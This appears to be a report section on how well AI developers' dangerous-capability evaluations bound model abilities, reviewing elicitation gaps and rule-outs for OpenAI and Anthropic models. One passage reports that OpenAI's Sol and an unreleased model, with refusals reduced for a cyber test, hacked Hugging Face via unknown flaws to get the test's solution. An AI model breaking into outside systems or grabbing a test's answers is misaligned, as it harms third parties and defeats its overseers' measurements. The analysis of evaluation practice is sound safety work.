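Whether a reasonable margin is enough depends on how much ability current elicitation leaves unused. Researchers have argued about this on AI safety forums, where one side expects better scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning to draw much more out of existing models. Companies move on to the next model before they have studied the last one properly, and people kept discovering new uses for GPT-3 long after its release. Failing to name a hidden ability today is weak evidence that nobody will find one over the next three years.

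Critics of the first view argue that evaluators have gained little from long tuning. METR put a lot of work into its scaffolds, but these critics say this raised scores less than waiting about six months for the next model would have. Developers now train models to work as agents, which probably brings out much of the capability that once required a clever scaffold. The critics also question whether any amount of elicitation could make a year-old model match today's best.

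Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's 2024 work for nearly the opposite claim, that elicitation mattered much more than model version on some agent tasks. Both claims could be true, because successive versions of one model may differ much less than successive generations of models.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified mostly support the view that models don't have large hidden abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 with only a command line scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in its best known scaffold. METR also compared its own scaffolds with commercial ones and found no clear sign that its own drew out much less ability. But these were software tasks with answers that a program can check, which is where developers have done the most training. More ability could remain unused in messier work, such as planning biology experiments, or in runs that use far more computing than usual.

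Even if the sceptics are right, the elicitation gap may be too large to ignore in a safety decision. OpenAI ruled out Critical cyber ability for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and its next flagship, Astra, met that threshold less than two months later. An elicitation gap as large as the difference between two successive models could therefore make a rule-out false.

### What happened to recent rule-outs

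The GPT-5.6 system card of July 9 contains one of the most explicit claims of an upper bound, with OpenAI writing that it tested Sol "to rule out the Critical capability level". In the main test, Sol searched for flaws in widely used, well-protected software such as browsers, with a large computing budget and many lines of investigation over several days. It found credible flaws in how programs used memory, and in some cases could read or change that memory in a controlled way, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI extended the conclusion to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they did worse than Sol on simpler tests.

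This was much better evidence than a list of failed prompts, because OpenAI gave Sol time, tools and software that checked its findings, and redirected its work when needed. But Sol failed fairly late in the process. OpenAI said the main bottleneck was judging which leads were worth pursuing, and a scaffold that ranked the leads better might have helped with that.

On July 21, twelve days after the card appeared, OpenAI disclosed that Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during an internal cyber test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the test's solution. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attack used at least three previously unknown flaws across the two companies'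 systems.

The incident casts doubt on the finding that Sol was below Critical, but doesn't clearly overturn it. One of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical is a model that devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal, and the break-in looks uncomfortably close to that. However, OpenAI later attributed much of the activity to the unreleased model, so the attack doesn't establish what Sol could have done alone. The systems involved also may not have been well protected in the sense OpenAI meant. On August 7, OpenAI still described Sol as High, not Critical.

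Epoch AI argues that the attack shouldn't have surprised anyone, because several benchmarks had already shown that the leading models could find new flaws and combine them. AISI's results in the system card fit this argument, since Sol completed a simulated attack on a less protected corporate network in seven of ten attempts. If Epoch AI is right, the problem was mainly that readers hadn't drawn the right conclusion from the scores, rather than that testers had failed to bring out the ability.

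OpenAI's assessment of Astra changed from "cannot rule out" on August 7 to Critical on September 1, after more tests and harder ones. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known browser flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI had already tightened security while the question was still open.

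Other developers and earlier reports also use "cannot rule out" as a reason for caution. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as explaining that it applied its stricter safeguard level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. Under this approach, safety is what has to be proven, so a weak test leads to more safeguards.

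Anthropic has become less confident in its claims about its most capable models. In June 2026, it judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross the threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It made a similar judgment about the next version, Fable 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It was firmer about automated AI research, writing in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers, an argument that relies on a large gap in capability. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, the company's 2026 policy puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

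OpenAI's wording isn't consistent. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". But reasoning effort is only one setting, and a better scaffold or more attempts could still raise the score. The Astra system card, published the following month, correctly calls such results lower bounds.

Later tests haven't clearly overturned any of these formal rule-outs, but that is only slightly reassuring because few people have tried. To try, a team would need a helpful-only copy of the model and a reason to spend weeks on one the company has already replaced. Outsiders could easily try on public hacking benchmarks, and there they raised the early low scores within months.
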